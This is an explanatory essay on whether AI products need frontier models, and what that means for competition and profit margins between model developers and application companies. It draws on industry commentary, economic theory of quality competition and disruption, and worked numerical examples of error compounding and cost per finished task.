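# Does an AI product need the best model? Capability thresholds, competitive advantage and profit margins

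## What is the argument that a good enough model is enough?

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, read and write text, write computer programs and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer without help. A handful of companies spend billions of dollars training the most capable models, and thousands of other companies build products on them. Since 2023, some investors, executives and analysts have argued that most of these products need only a model that is good enough for the job. If so, the profits from AI should go mainly to the companies that control the relationship with customers, and much less to those that train models.

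A shop's support chatbot answers questions about deliveries, returns and lost passwords. Once it gets nearly all of them right and hands the rest to a person, a better model would improve little, and the shop would rather pay less. A coding agent, by contrast, works alone on changes to a program, perhaps completing a task that would take an engineer a full day. One error midway can spoil the hours of work that follow, so a model that fails slightly less often may be worth several times the price. Much of the disagreement is about how many products resemble the chatbot, and for how long they will.

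A frontier model, or "state of the art" model, is one of the most capable on sale at a given time. A product's capability threshold is the lowest model performance at which the product is worth buying. (AI companies' safety policies use the phrase differently, for levels of dangerous ability.) The chatbot's threshold is well below the frontier. The coding agent's may be at the frontier or above it. If it is above, nobody can yet sell a coding agent worth buying.

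### Who sells what to whom

Money in AI passes along a chain of businesses. Chip companies such as Nvidia and TSMC supply the processors. Cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, put the processors in data centres and rent out computing power. Model developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot use that power to train and run general-purpose models. Application companies sell finished products built on rented models or their own. Some companies do several of these things. Microsoft, for example, runs a cloud, sells Office, trains models and has rights to use OpenAI's models.

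Model developers usually bill application companies by the token, a unit of text equal to about three-quarters of an English word. Inference cost is the cost of running a trained model to answer requests. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. An application company that charges $20 a month and spends $8 on tokens and hosting has a gross margin of 60%, and must still pay its engineers and rent from the remaining $12. In *Ways to think about token pricing*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans cited reports in July 2026 that model developers had gross margins of 40–50% on inference. Those margins exclude the cost of training the next model.

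Buyers should compare models by the cost per finished task, because the price per token is a poor guide to it. A model at a third of the token price saves nothing if it needs four attempts, or if a person has to repair the result. The cost per task depends partly on the harness, the software that gives a model tools, files, memory and checks. Buyers can also use routing, which sends each request to the cheapest model likely to handle it. Open-weight models give buyers more options, because anyone can download their parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and run the models on suitable hardware.

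### The argument in steps

1. Every product has a capability threshold, and capability beyond it adds little that customers notice.
2. Soon after one model passes the threshold, several competing models pass it too, often including an open-weight one.
3. Buyers can then choose among adequate models, so they pay little for extra capability, and prices fall towards the inference cost.
4. What stays scarce is whatever a rival cannot rent: customers, private data, a place in people's daily work.
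5. Companies that hold those things keep their margins, and companies that only train models lose theirs.

Prices should be low when there are many interchangeable suppliers. This is fairly ordinary economic logic, although in formal models of quality competition it holds only under certain conditions. Nearly all the other claims in the list are factual and could turn out to be false.

In *When will language models be good enough?*, the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel (2026) uses airliners to illustrate the threshold at which a technology is good enough. In the 1960s Boeing's main hope was a supersonic aircraft, and the 747 was something of a side project. Sixty years later airliners still look like the 747, because halving the time of an Atlantic crossing was not worth the expense. Raffel also recounts how the programmer Simon Willison gave Anthropic's Fable model a small display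 bug to fix. Fable built a framework for running the program and taking screenshots before it changed two lines of code. Raffel suspects that a weaker model with the right tools would have done better.

For other tasks, the threshold is harder to reach and easier to underestimate. In *Are better models better?* (January 2025), Evans described asking ChatGPT how many elevator operators worked in the United States in 1980. The census figure is 21,982. The model answered incorrectly on its own, again when given the census document, and again when told where in the document to look. That model is long out of date, but the problem was a general one. Evans could not tell whether an answer was right without doing the work himself, so an answer that was merely more likely to be right was no use to him. For such tasks, a modest gain in reliability can make a worthless product valuable, and buyers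 have good reason to pay for it.

The claim that several suppliers soon catch up has a better record so far. In February 2026, Evans counted about half a dozen organisations with roughly equal frontier models, overtaking one another every few weeks, with Chinese developers some six months behind (*How will OpenAI compete?*). OpenAI drew level that July, after Fable had led for a couple of weeks (Evans, 2026, *12 July 2026*). In October, Meta joined the frontier with Muse Wonder. Three days later it published the weights of a separate model, according to Nick Patience (2026) in *Patience on AI*.

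This could still change. Evans points to chipmaking, where the cost of a leading factory doubled about every four years until the number of companies at the cutting edge had fallen from dozens to one. Governments might restrict open-weight models. Models might also learn continuously from their users, so that the most popular one improved fastest and stayed ahead.

Cheap, adequate models also have to be available. Evans described a supply crunch in July 2026, and a shortage can keep prices high even when there are many suppliers. Kulp (2026) found in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* that large companies were still mostly testing open-weight models that August. Their limited adoption matters less if Patience is right that open-weight models can set market prices without winning much of the market. A customer who could credibly switch to one may get a discount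 from their current supplier.

The last two steps assume that model developers stay where they are in the chain, but developers are already moving into applications. In *Up the Stack*, Arvind Narayanan and Kapur expect this move to let developers escape the commodity trap, but also to create a new problem by making it hard for customers to leave. The companies that train the models may then also be the ones that hold the customers.

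### From a leaked memo to the "winner's curse"

The best-known early version of this argument is a memo by Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, who circulated it inside the company in early April 2023, according to Fortune (2023). Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the text on 4 May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. A moat, a term Fortune traced to the investor Warren Buffett, is an advantage that rivals cannot quickly copy and that lets a company keep its prices above its costs.

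Sernau's evidence was amateur work on Meta's LLaMA model, which had leaked in early March. Within weeks, outsiders had it running on laptops and phones. They adapted it for about $100 a time using LoRA, which trains a small correction to a model instead of changing every parameter. By Sernau's account, they were doing with $100 and 13 billion parameters what Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion parameters. In one comparison with ChatGPT, users preferred Koala, a small open model, or had no preference more than half the time. Sernau concluded that Google had "no secret sauce" and that people would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good.

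Patel and Ahmad said they disagreed with the memo, and so did Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in an interview with The Verge that techyes reposted. They had reason to disagree, because ratings of short chats cannot show whether two models are equally good at long or difficult work, and Sernau himself called one of the evaluation methods suspect. Sernau's point about price has held up better than his expectation that small models would win because people could improve them faster. The open-weight model that Meta released in October 2026 has 816 billion parameters, which suggests that open models have kept up partly by growing very large.

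The investor Tomasz Tunguz reached a similar conclusion from test scores. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, OpenAI's scores rose from 32% with GPT-2 to 86% with GPT-4, and the scores of models of different sizes and from different companies were converging. Tunguz inferred that value in the model layer "should collapse", and that companies would win through product and distribution instead. Distribution means a company's existing routes to users, such as an operating system, an office suite or users' habits. But scores on any test with a maximum bunch together as models approach it, even if the models still differ on harder work. Tunguz partly acknowledged this by limiting the forecast to "this metric".

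Evans has made this argument most persistently. In February 2025 he wrote that the leading developers had "no moat or defensibility except access to capital", a passage quoted in Robotwave's *Models Aren't Moats*. He repeated the claim on stage in London that May, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Leading AI labs have no 'moat' except access to capital*. In later essays he explained that Windows grew stronger with every user, because more users attracted more developers, whose programs attracted more users. He sees no such loop for language models. When an application company calls a model through the cloud, its customers don't know or care which model it is. Evans was more cautious in July 2026, when he wrote that nobody could yet know the outcome, only that every current trend pointed towards models becoming low-margin infrastructure and that something would have to change for developers to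 escape this.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made this argument in November 2025, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him in *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI* why model developers would not end up with all the margin. He replied that a developer might suffer a "winner's curse", because after doing the hard work of invention it is "one copy away from that being commoditized". (In auction theory, the phrase refers to the highest bidder's tendency to have overestimated the prize.) A company with its own data and a good harness could take an open-weight model, train it further on that data and move most of its work to that model.

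People tend to leave out the conditions Nadella attached. He said the reasoning holds as long as several models compete and an open-source model keeps them in check, but that a single model far ahead of all others would take everything. He also said the argument could be made both ways. Microsoft, which sells cloud computing and office software, would gain if he were right.

In Stratechery's 2026 *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, Nadella said that a company's moat is its tacit knowledge, which is what its people know but have never written down. His example was an agent for the farm cooperative Land O'Lakes, where he said a model with 5 billion parameters delivered the same outcome as one with 500 billion.

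### The next model as a threat

The main objection is that a model does not stay good enough for long. On a podcast in April 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said founders could build as if models would stay the same or as if they would keep improving at the same pace, and that 95% of them should bet on improvement (20VC newsletter, 2024). He said companies that built only around GPT-4's shortcomings would get "steamrolled" (The Decoder, *Sam Altman explains why OpenAI might steamroll your AI startup*). His colleague Brad Lightcap suggested testing a company by asking whether a model a hundred times better would help it or make it pointless.

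Altman sells models, so he has every reason to want founders to be eager for the next one. At Startup School in 2026 he went further, saying that the next six months might bring as much progress as the previous two years, according to The AI Corner's *Sam Altman*. Even near that pace, a product designed around what today's models cannot do could become unnecessary before it had paid for itself. Yet in the same talk Altman predicted that startups founded now would be worth more than those of the past. So he objects to one way of building on models but still sees plenty of room for application companies.

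GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, is an example of this threat. Microsoft had the customers, the most popular code editor and the site where programmers store their work, but owning the customers did not protect Copilot's market share once a new model had changed what a coding product was. The analyst Dylan Patel, who joined the November 2025 interview, told Nadella that Copilot had gone from nearly the whole market for coding agents to under a quarter of it in a year, while annualised sales in that market grew from about $500 million to $5–6 billion. Nadella later explained to Stratechery that "Anthropic showed up with a model." Copilot's own revenue still roughly doubled, and Microsoft could offer Anthropic's models inside it.

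Robotwave defends the application layer by arguing that better models wipe out products whose only advantage was a temporary gap in what models could do, but strengthen products that rely on private data, legal accountability and knowledge of a trade. This is close to Lightcap's test, so the two camps disagree less here than their slogans imply. An application company that rents its model can switch to a better one when it goes on sale, but it is in danger if the better model makes its product unnecessary.

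### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who say that models are becoming a commodity may mean that a product can succeed without the best model, that the best model gives no advantage, or that model developers cannot earn good margins. People often use evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

The claim that a product can succeed without the best model is the most modest one and the easiest to support. AT&T runs about 40% of its AI work on open models and aims for 70% within a year, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Financial Times. In the same report, Tinder's technology chief, Vinay Kuruvila, says frontier models are already capable enough for about 90% of the company's tasks. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it means only that those tasks need nothing better than current frontier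 models, not that a cheaper model can already do them.

The claim that the best model gives no advantage is much stronger, because it would have to hold for the hardest work as well as the easiest. Under AT&T's own target, 30% of its work would still not run on open models. Copilot's loss of market share is direct evidence against the claim, at least in coding.

Whether developers can earn good margins is a separate question, because margins depend on how many rivals sell the same thing and how easily buyers can switch. Two of Evans's comparisons show that margins can't be inferred from how capable a model a product needs. Plenty of devices work well with older chips, yet TSMC, which has a near-monopoly on the most advanced ones, earns good margins (though its profit is less than half of Apple's). Almost everyone needs mobile networks, whose traffic has grown by several orders of magnitude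 in twenty years, and the industry takes in about a trillion dollars a year, but its share prices have stayed flat. Dylan Patel raised the same difficulty with Nadella. By his figures, Anthropic's gross margin on inference rose from well below 40% to above 60% during 2025, even as competing models, including open-weight ones, multiplied.

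## When does economic theory expect extra quality to stop paying?

In economic theory, a developer's margin might rise or disappear as it gains more competitors, depending largely on how buyers value quality. An example with invented numbers illustrates this.

Supplier A's model has a quality of 100 and costs 3 per task to run. Supplier B's has a quality of 80 and costs 1. Both suppliers have already paid for training. Buyers know both qualities and take whichever offer leaves them better off.

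| What buyers value | Who makes the sale | Price | Seller's margin per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any quality above 70, worth 10 | B | just under 3 | nearly 2 |
| Every point of quality, worth 0.2 | A | just under 5 | nearly 2 |
| Any quality above 90, worth 10 | A | 10 | 7 |

When the requirement is 70, both models meet it, so A's extra quality is worth nothing. B charges just under 3, which A cannot match without losing money, so A sells nothing. B's margin comes entirely from its lower running cost. If a third supplier matched B's quality and cost, the price would fall to 1, and no supplier would earn anything towards the cost of training.

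If each point is worth 0.2 to a buyer, A's 20-point lead is worth 4. B cannot charge less than 1, so A can charge just under 5. A's margin is the value of its lead (4) minus the extra cost of running the better model (2). If B improves to 90 at the same cost, A's lead is worth only 2 and its margin disappears, even though its model is no worse than before.

B lowers A's price even when B sells nothing. Without B, A could charge these buyers up to 20, which is what a task done at quality 100 is worth to them. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the economics of AI agents, describes the same effect, in which a credible open-weight alternative strengthens buyers' bargaining position "even at zero market share". Patience made a similar argument.

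If the requirement rises to 90, B's model is useless to these buyers at any price. A can charge the full 10 until somebody else passes 90. If the newcomer's model also costs 3 to run, the price then drops to 3.

### Buyers who already have enough

In *Demand Heterogeneity and Technology Evolution* (2001), the strategy scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal used a simulation to study what happens as a technology improves past its buyers' needs. Each simulated buyer had a minimum performance, which corresponds to the capability threshold, and a highest price they would pay for a product that just reached it. A product below the minimum is "junk" to that buyer even if it is nearly free. Above the minimum, extra performance still has value, but each further unit adds less.

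A buyer with low minimum requirements may still pay a high price. Adner and Levinthal's example is the early Xerox copier, which ordinary offices found too complex and unreliable. Firms that made master plates for offset printing bought it because it fitted into one specialised step of their work. Strong early sales of a crude product therefore don't show that it is close to meeting most people's needs.

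In their formula, a buyer's benefit is the product's performance minus the buyer's minimum, plus one. With the values they used, a buyer is indifferent between two products when the ratio of their prices equals the fourth root of the ratio of their benefits. For a buyer with a minimum of 70, A's benefit is 31 and B's is 11, so A can charge about 30% more than B. If both models gain 100 points, A is still 20 points ahead, but its premium shrinks to about 4%. If A cost 10% more to run than B, its supplier could afford to compete before the improvement but not after.

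The simulation had two competing firms and 100 buyers. In each round the firms could improve performance, cut costs or do both. While the technology was new and crude, they began by improving performance, and prices rose. Then they concentrated on cutting costs to reach more buyers, and prices fell. Finally, once most buyers were satisfied, performance kept rising while prices stayed roughly level. Adner and Levinthal saw the same pattern in personal computers, whose average price stayed around $2,000 between 1992 and 1996 while computing power more than quadrupled.

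In a simulation, competing firms kept improving their products even when buyers would pay almost nothing for the improvements, because a buyer choosing between two products at the same price still takes the better one. A monopolist in the same simulation eventually stopped innovating. Frequent releases of better AI models are therefore weak evidence that customers value the improvements, since the developers may only be trying not to lose customers to one another.

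The simulation is less informative about profits. Adner and Levinthal fixed prices at 20% above cost in the runs they reported, so the profit margin was an assumption. (Letting firms choose the most profitable price produced the same pattern of innovation.) The simulated firms also looked only one round ahead.

The assumption that matters most for AI is that buyers' minimum requirements never change. Adner and Levinthal gave the personal computer as the standard counterexample, because new software such as Windows 95 kept raising the performance people needed. They added that a company that can raise its customers' requirements can postpone the hard competition that starts once buyers are satisfied. A model developer could do this by opening up uses that older models can't handle well enough, such as tasks so long that small errors add up. But new uses can also lower the requirement. In 1997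 the internet gave people a reason to buy a computer that didn't need to be powerful, and machines under $1,000 suddenly appeared.

Adner extended this work in *When Are Technologies Disruptive?* (2002), which examines when a product for one group of buyers can take over another group's market. This depends on how similar the groups' preferences are, and on whether one group values the other's product more than the other group values theirs. Once buyers have more performance than they need, a lower price can win them over to a product they would earlier have rejected. Adner and Zemsky modeled the problem mathematically in *Disruptive Technologies and the Emergence of Competition* (2005). The threat to the established technology depends, among other things, on how many firms use each technology and whether they can charge different customers different prices. The working-paper version reports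 that when a takeover happens, prices fall and society as a whole gains.

### Overshooting, and where the profits go next

The Harvard professor Clayton Christensen made the best-known claim that products come to exceed their customers' needs. As Christensen, McDonald and colleagues (2018) recount in *Disruptive Innovation*, it began with a study of disk drives. Established manufacturers usually led when an innovation improved capacity or recording density, which their customers had always wanted. They struggled when newcomers introduced drives that were worse on those measures but smaller, lighter and more rugged. Christensen inferred that technology often improves faster than customers' needs grow. Leading companies then sell more performance than many customers can use, which leaves room for simpler, cheaper products.

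A small open-weight model that runs on a company's own computers fits this description fairly well. The leading AI companies fit Christensen's account less well. In his account, leading companies neglect the bottom of the market because its margins are low and their best customers don't want the product, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell small, cheap models alongside their best ones.

It is also unclear how common overshooting is. *Foundations for Growth*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, presents it as the pattern in "almost every industry". But for *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (2015), in the same journal, Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh asked experts about 77 cases that Christensen and a co-author had used as examples. Only seven matched all four main elements of the theory, one of which is overshooting. The other cases could have failed on a different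 element, so this doesn't show that overshooting is rare, but it is a reason to check for it in each market.

Christensen's second claim is that profits shift once a product is good enough. *Skate to Where the Money Will Be* (Christensen, Raynor and Verlinden, 2001) argues that while a product still falls short of customers' needs, companies do best by designing all its parts together, because that gets the most performance out of them. Once it meets most customers' needs, companies compete on price, convenience and customisation. Parts become standardised, specialists can supply them, and profits move to whichever parts still need to improve. Microsoft's *Modularization vs. Integration*, a summary of the idea for software developers, says Christensen later called this the "law of conservation of attractive profits".

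Christensen's main historical example counts against a common use of this idea, which is to argue that application companies will profit once models become standard parts. Christensen, Raynor and Verlinden wrote that IBM had 70% of the mainframe market and 95% of its profits when it decided in the early 1980s to buy operating systems and processor chips from other companies. Microsoft and Intel, which supplied those parts, went on to take most of the computer industry's profits. Notes on a 2004 talk by Christensen, *OSBC2004*, say that in a modular industry the money goes to "the maker of the subsystems and components" and not to the company that assembles them.

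Like IBM, an application company that rents a model has the customer but depends on another company's component. Christensen's theory predicts that the model's developer will earn the profit if the model is what limits the product, as with a coding agent. If the model is adequate but connecting it to a hospital's records is difficult, the profit goes to whoever can do that well. But the theory offers no way to measure in advance which part is "not good enough", so it can explain almost any outcome afterwards.

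### Why a large market may have room for only a few suppliers

Economists call products vertically differentiated when buyers agree on which is better but differ in how much they will pay for quality. Michael Mussa and Sherwin Rosen found in *Monopoly and Product Quality* (1978) that a monopolist selling to such buyers has a reason to make its cheaper versions worse, or to drop them, so that customers who care about quality pay more for the best one.

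Suppose that A buys B and now sells both models. For every demanding buyer, who values a point of quality at 0.2, there are ten modest buyers, who value it at 0.05. The modest buyers will pay 4 for the weaker model. A demanding buyer could also get the weaker model for 4, and it is worth 16 to them, so they will pay at most 8 for the better model instead of 20. Selling both models still makes a profit of 35 from these eleven buyers, compared with 17 from selling only the better model to the demanding buyer. If there were only two modest buyers for every demanding one, selling both would make a profit of 11, and the company would do better to withdraw the weaker model and make 17.

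A company cannot withdraw its rival's product. *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation* (1982), by Avner Shaked and John Sutton, models competing firms that choose their quality before they set prices. Two firms with the same quality would drive the price down to cost, but both can make money if they choose different qualities.

The same thing happens with A and B if buyers' tastes vary enough. Suppose the value of a quality point is spread evenly among buyers from 0 to 0.4, so the average is still 0.2. Prices then settle at about 7.2 for A and 3.4 for B, where neither seller would gain by changing its own price. A serves 52% of buyers at a margin of about 4.2 per task, B serves 37% at about 2.4, and the rest buy nothing. Each seller could win more customers with a lower price, but would earn less from those it already has. The best model can therefore sell at a premium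 while cheaper ones remain profitable.

In *Natural Oligopolies* (1983), Shaked and Sutton found that when better quality adds little to the cost of each unit, only a limited number of firms can win any customers, however large the market becomes. If all buyers would choose the best product even when every supplier sold at running cost, a weaker supplier would have no customers it could count on.

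A and B do not meet that condition. A's 20 extra points add 2 to its running cost, or 0.1 per point. If both sold at cost, buyers who value a point at less than 0.1 would choose B. If A's running cost were as low as B's, everyone would choose A.

For AI, the expected number of suppliers therefore depends on how models improve. A developer pays for training once, but pays for inference on every task. If better models come mainly from more training, Shaked and Sutton's result suggests there will be only a handful of suppliers. If they come from larger models or from spending more tokens on each answer, the cost per task rises and cheaper suppliers can keep their customers. Both kinds of improvement are common, so the theory alone can't predict the number of suppliers.

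Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) explains why more firms may not enter a market as it grows. A sunk cost is one a company cannot recover if it leaves the market. Companies have little choice about some sunk costs, such as the cost of building a factory of the smallest efficient size. Other sunk costs are endogenous, meaning that companies choose how much to spend to beat their rivals. Advertising and research are the usual examples, and training a frontier model is another.

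If A earns 2 on each of a million tasks, it has 2 million to spend on training. If the market grows to ten million tasks, it has 20 million. If buyers respond to quality, A or a rival will find it worthwhile to spend much of that on a better model, and a supplier that still spends 2 million will fall behind. The cost of competing therefore rises as the market grows. Sutton compared twenty food and drink industries in six countries. Larger markets could have many small firms where companies advertised little, but where they advertised heavily, a few firms kept a large share even in the largest markets. Chipmaking, which Evans used as a warning about AI, followed a similar course as factories became more expensive.

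This depends on buyers continuing to reward quality. If they treat everything above 70 as equal, additional training wins no customers, and companies have no reason to keep racing. Even then, there may not be many suppliers, because Sutton also showed that fierce price competition discourages entry. Two identical suppliers that push the price down to 1 recover none of their training costs, and a company that foresees this will not train the second model.

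This is a problem for the argument that good enough models will become cheap commodities. Prices can stay close to inference cost only if somebody keeps training new models without needing to recover the training cost by selling them. A cloud company might do it to sell computing power, or a government might pay for it. Otherwise some suppliers should leave the market, and prices can then rise again.

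Sutton's later book, *Technology and Market Structure* (1998), added that concentration depends on whether research for one use also helps with others. When each use needs its own research, specialists can survive in separate parts of the market. General-purpose models make that harder, because one training run improves the product for programmers, lawyers and shops at once. But if a small model does as well as a huge one in Nadella's Land O'Lakes example, a company can serve that use without competing to build the best model.

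### What a model must be combined with

Who keeps the difference between what a finished product is worth and what the model costs depends on competition among application companies. In the earlier example with a requirement of 70, an application company might buy each task from B for just under 3 and deliver a result worth 10 to its customer. It can keep about 7, less its own costs, if no other company can reach that customer. But if ten application companies can rent the same model and reach the same customer, competition passes most of the 7 on to the customer, and the model's low price does little for their margins.

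David Teece's *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986) is the standard explanation of why companies that invent something often earn less from it than their imitators do. When an invention is easy to copy and the industry has settled on a basic design, the profits tend to go to whoever controls the complementary assets, which are the other things needed to turn the invention into a successful product, such as factories, sales forces and repair services.

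EMI, a British company, developed the CT scanner, which combines X-ray images into a picture of the inside of the body. It began selling scanners in the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed training, support and servicing for such a complicated machine, and competitors such as General Electric were better placed to provide them. By 1979 EMI had lost its lead, and by 1981 it had left the business. EMI's engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the scanner, but competitors could copy it more easily than EMI could build a medical sales and service organisation.

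Teece distinguished assets by how closely they depend on the invention. A generic asset, such as an ordinary office or a standard server, is available to anyone at a market price and gives nobody much power. A specialised asset depends on the invention, or the invention depends on it. A cospecialised asset and the invention depend on each other, as do container ships and the ports that can unload them. An application company's customer list or data is valuable in Teece's sense only if a competitor could not build or buy something similar.

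Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Krieger and Abhishek Nagaraj applied this reasoning to generative AI in *Old Moats for New Models* (2024). They asked whether developers can keep control of the knowledge behind their models, and whether entering the market requires infrastructure and capabilities that established companies can keep to themselves. They concluded that tight control over these complementary assets would probably concentrate the market and leave newcomers in subordinate roles. They suggested remedies, including shared access to the assets. They also thought the best hope for open-source AI might be a "rogue" technology giant that gave models away to hurt its competitors.

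That reasoning supports half of the case against the model developers, which is that a good model may not be enough to earn a profit. It doesn't imply that most application companies will profit instead, because the scarce assets may belong to a few very large technology firms. If one of those firms gave its models away, it would also solve Sutton's problem of who pays to train cheap models, but only for as long as doing so suited its strategy. GitHub Copilot's loss of market share is hard to explain with this theory, because Microsoft had almost every complementary asset a coding product could need. Complementary assets may decide who profits when competing models are close substitutes, and matter less when one model makes a new kind of product possible.

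The owner of the assets is not always obvious, either. He and colleagues argue that as token prices fall, profits move to interfaces and to stored information, such as an agent's memory of earlier work. They base this claim on earlier research on competition and do not derive it. Their examples include memory services and formats for calling tools, which model developers can own as easily as application companies can. A customer whose records are stored in a developer's memory service may find it hard to leave, even when another model is equally good.

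### Formal models of developers and their customers

Economists have begun to describe the relationship between developers and application companies mathematically. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) examines how open a developer should be. In the paper's scenario, an application company rents the developer's model and adapts it to its own product. In a second period, a rival developer offers an alternative at a low fee.

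The application company's staff learn how the model behaves by using it, which makes it cheaper to adapt again and gives the company a reason to stay with the developer. The developer can make its model easier to adapt by publishing weights, tools or documentation, but some of what it publishes also helps the company move to the rival. In the range Xu and colleagues study, the company stays if kQ ≥ η, where k is the strength of learning, Q is the amount of adaptation in the first period, and η is the developer's openness.

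One of their illustrations has a high fee of 2.5, a low fee of 0.5 and a maximum openness of 1.5. Applying their formulas to it gives three quite different strategies:

- If k is 0.1, the developer earns most by charging the high fee with full openness and letting the customer leave later. Xu and colleagues call this Harvest.
- If k is 0.2, it keeps the high fee but cuts openness to 0.33 so that the customer stays. This is Defend.
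- If k is 0.25, it drops the initial fee to 0.5 and raises openness to 1.29, because heavier use now builds enough experience to keep the customer. This is Dominate.

Xu and colleagues show that a developer can keep a customer without having a better model. But under all the conditions they consider, it has to match the rival's low fee to keep the customer in the second period. They also find that customers are harder to keep when their experience carries over to another model. An application company therefore has good reason to build tests and tools that work with several models.

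Xu and colleagues assume that the developers' underlying capabilities are equal, and say that their analysis is for cases where differences in capability are small. In the earlier example, A and B would both have a quality of 100. Xu and colleagues therefore assume that rivals have caught up, which is one of the main points in dispute, and their formal model cannot show whether buyers would pay for a better AI model. They also fix the rival's fee at the low level and assume that the application company considers only its current profit when deciding how much to adapt.

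*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) assumes almost the opposite, that customers respond to price and quality and there is no level at which quality is good enough. In the paper's setup, one developer supplies two competing application companies, much as OpenAI has supplied the rival legal services Harvey and Thomson Reuters. The companies improve the developer's model with their own data, and pay the developer both for that adaptation and for each use.

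Under these assumptions, the formulas of Qian and colleagues give the developer more than twice the margin per use of either application company if adaptation is too expensive to be worthwhile. A better underlying model raises the price the developer charges. When the application companies compete more on quality, they spend more on adaptation, and the developer's profit rises while theirs fall. More competition on price can reduce the developer's profit and increase theirs.

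Similarly, cheaper computing raises the developer's profit but may reduce the application companies' profits, even though it lowers the cost of an input. Cheaper adaptation can lead both companies to spend more to outdo each other, leaving neither with much of an advantage.

These results depend on the application companies being unable to switch developers or download an open-weight model, so no alternative holds down the developer's fees the way B holds down A's price. If a second developer offered an equally good model on the same terms, each application company could threaten to leave, and the first developer would have to cut its fees or offer something its rival could not.

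## Which products have a fixed requirement, and which keep gaining from better models?

Most AI products combine tasks with different requirements. A legal AI product might sort incoming email, which requires little capability, and draft arguments for a large lawsuit, where a better model could help win the case. Anthropic sells models for both kinds of work. Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5* (2026) describes four tiers, priced from $0.10 to $40 per million tokens.

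Long tasks gain more from a better model than short ones. A filter that sorts support messages into categories makes one decision per message, and once it is right 98% of the time, a better model can improve it only slightly. An agent that updates records across several programs may take hundreds of steps, and a mistake in any of them can ruin the result.

The consequences of an error matter just as much. Raffel asks whether a taco recipe needs a model that can solve open problems in mathematics. It doesn't, partly because a bad taco does little harm. But an insurer may lose thousands of dollars if its AI agent approves a claim that the policy excludes.

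Some work is also much easier to check. Code often comes with tests that a computer can run in minutes, so a company can use a cheap model and discard any code that fails. A company that uses AI to translate a contract into a language none of its staff can read has no such test, so it needs a model it can trust without checking, as Evans did when he asked about elevator operators.

When users compete with one another, unlike people planning holidays, how good a model they need depends on the models their rivals use. If two hedge funds use models to forecast the same share prices, the fund with the better forecasts makes money at the other's expense, however good both models are.

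Finally, some users ask for more once a model can do more. A programmer who finds that an agent can fix a bug may next give it a whole feature to build, whereas a customer who has reset a password wants nothing further.

These properties can favour different models for the same product. Coding tasks can be long and programmers keep asking for more, which favours the best model, but tests make much of the work easy to check, which favours cheap models. This is partly why both sides of the argument can cite coding as evidence.

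### How errors compound

If every step of a task has to succeed, and failures are independent, the chance of finishing is the success rate per step raised to the power of the number of steps. A model that gets 95% of steps right will finish a 20-step task about 36% of the time. At 99% per step it finishes 82% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes 98%. Going from 95% to 99% more than doubles the number of finished tasks, although a test of single steps would show a gain of only four percentage points.

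*Claude Fable 5.1 on Signal65 PINNACLE* (Shrout, 2026) applies this reasoning to a test of office work by the analyst firm Signal65. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 completed 276 of 280 jobs, or 98.6%. Shrout calculated that it would complete a chain of five IT jobs about 90% of the time, after also counting errors in finding documents. Gemma-4-31B, a small open-weight model, completed more than half of the single jobs but would fail 83% of the five-job IT chains. The chain figures are estimates because Signal65 assumed the number of steps and did not run whole chains.

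Agents can do better than the simple formula implies if they notice mistakes and try again. Suppose a check catches every failed step and the agent gets one more attempt at it. If each attempt succeeds 95% of the time, both attempts fail in only one step out of 400, and a 20-step task succeeds about 95% of the time. If the check misses one failure in five, the task's success rate drops to about 79%.

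An agent needs fewer steps if it can check its work as it goes. An agent that repeats each failed step until it succeeds takes about 21 steps on average to finish the task. One that can check only the final result has to run the whole task almost three times on average, which takes about 56 steps.

Retries help much less when a model keeps making the same mistake, and they don't help at all if the 5% consists of steps the model cannot do. For work without an automatic check, software can combine several answers instead. The newsletter *Zhipu’s GLM-5.2 is the new top open model* reports that on 100 research tasks, running Claude Opus 4.8 twice and merging the answers raised its score by nearly seven points. A panel of three cheaper models scored within a point of Fable 5 at roughly half the cost.

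Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the gap between the top models was shrinking, and that competition was shifting towards cost, reliability and usefulness. But on long tasks, much of a more capable model's advantage is its reliability. Raising the share of steps a model gets right from 98% to 99% would raise its success rate on a 100-step task from 13% to 37%.

### What a finished task costs

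Suppose one model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 95% of the time, while another costs $0.10 and succeeds 85% of the time. A person repairs each failure. The expected cost of a finished task is the price of the attempt plus the failure rate times the cost of a repair.

| Cost of repairing a failure | $1 model | $0.10 model |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $1.25 | $0.85 |
| $9 | $1.45 | $1.45 |
| $50 | $3.50 | $7.60 |

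The break-even repair cost is the difference in price divided by the difference in success rate, here $0.90 / 0.10 = $9. The repair cost should include any harm done before somebody notices the failure. It might be $5 for a misfiled document and $50 for a wrong change to a customer's bill.

Cheap checking can make the cheap model the better choice instead. If an automatic test catches every failure, and each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, no person has to repair anything. The cheap model then finishes a task for about $0.12 on average, compared with $1.05 for the expensive one. If a person has to check each attempt, the expensive model becomes the better choice once a check costs more than about $7.55, because it needs fewer checks.

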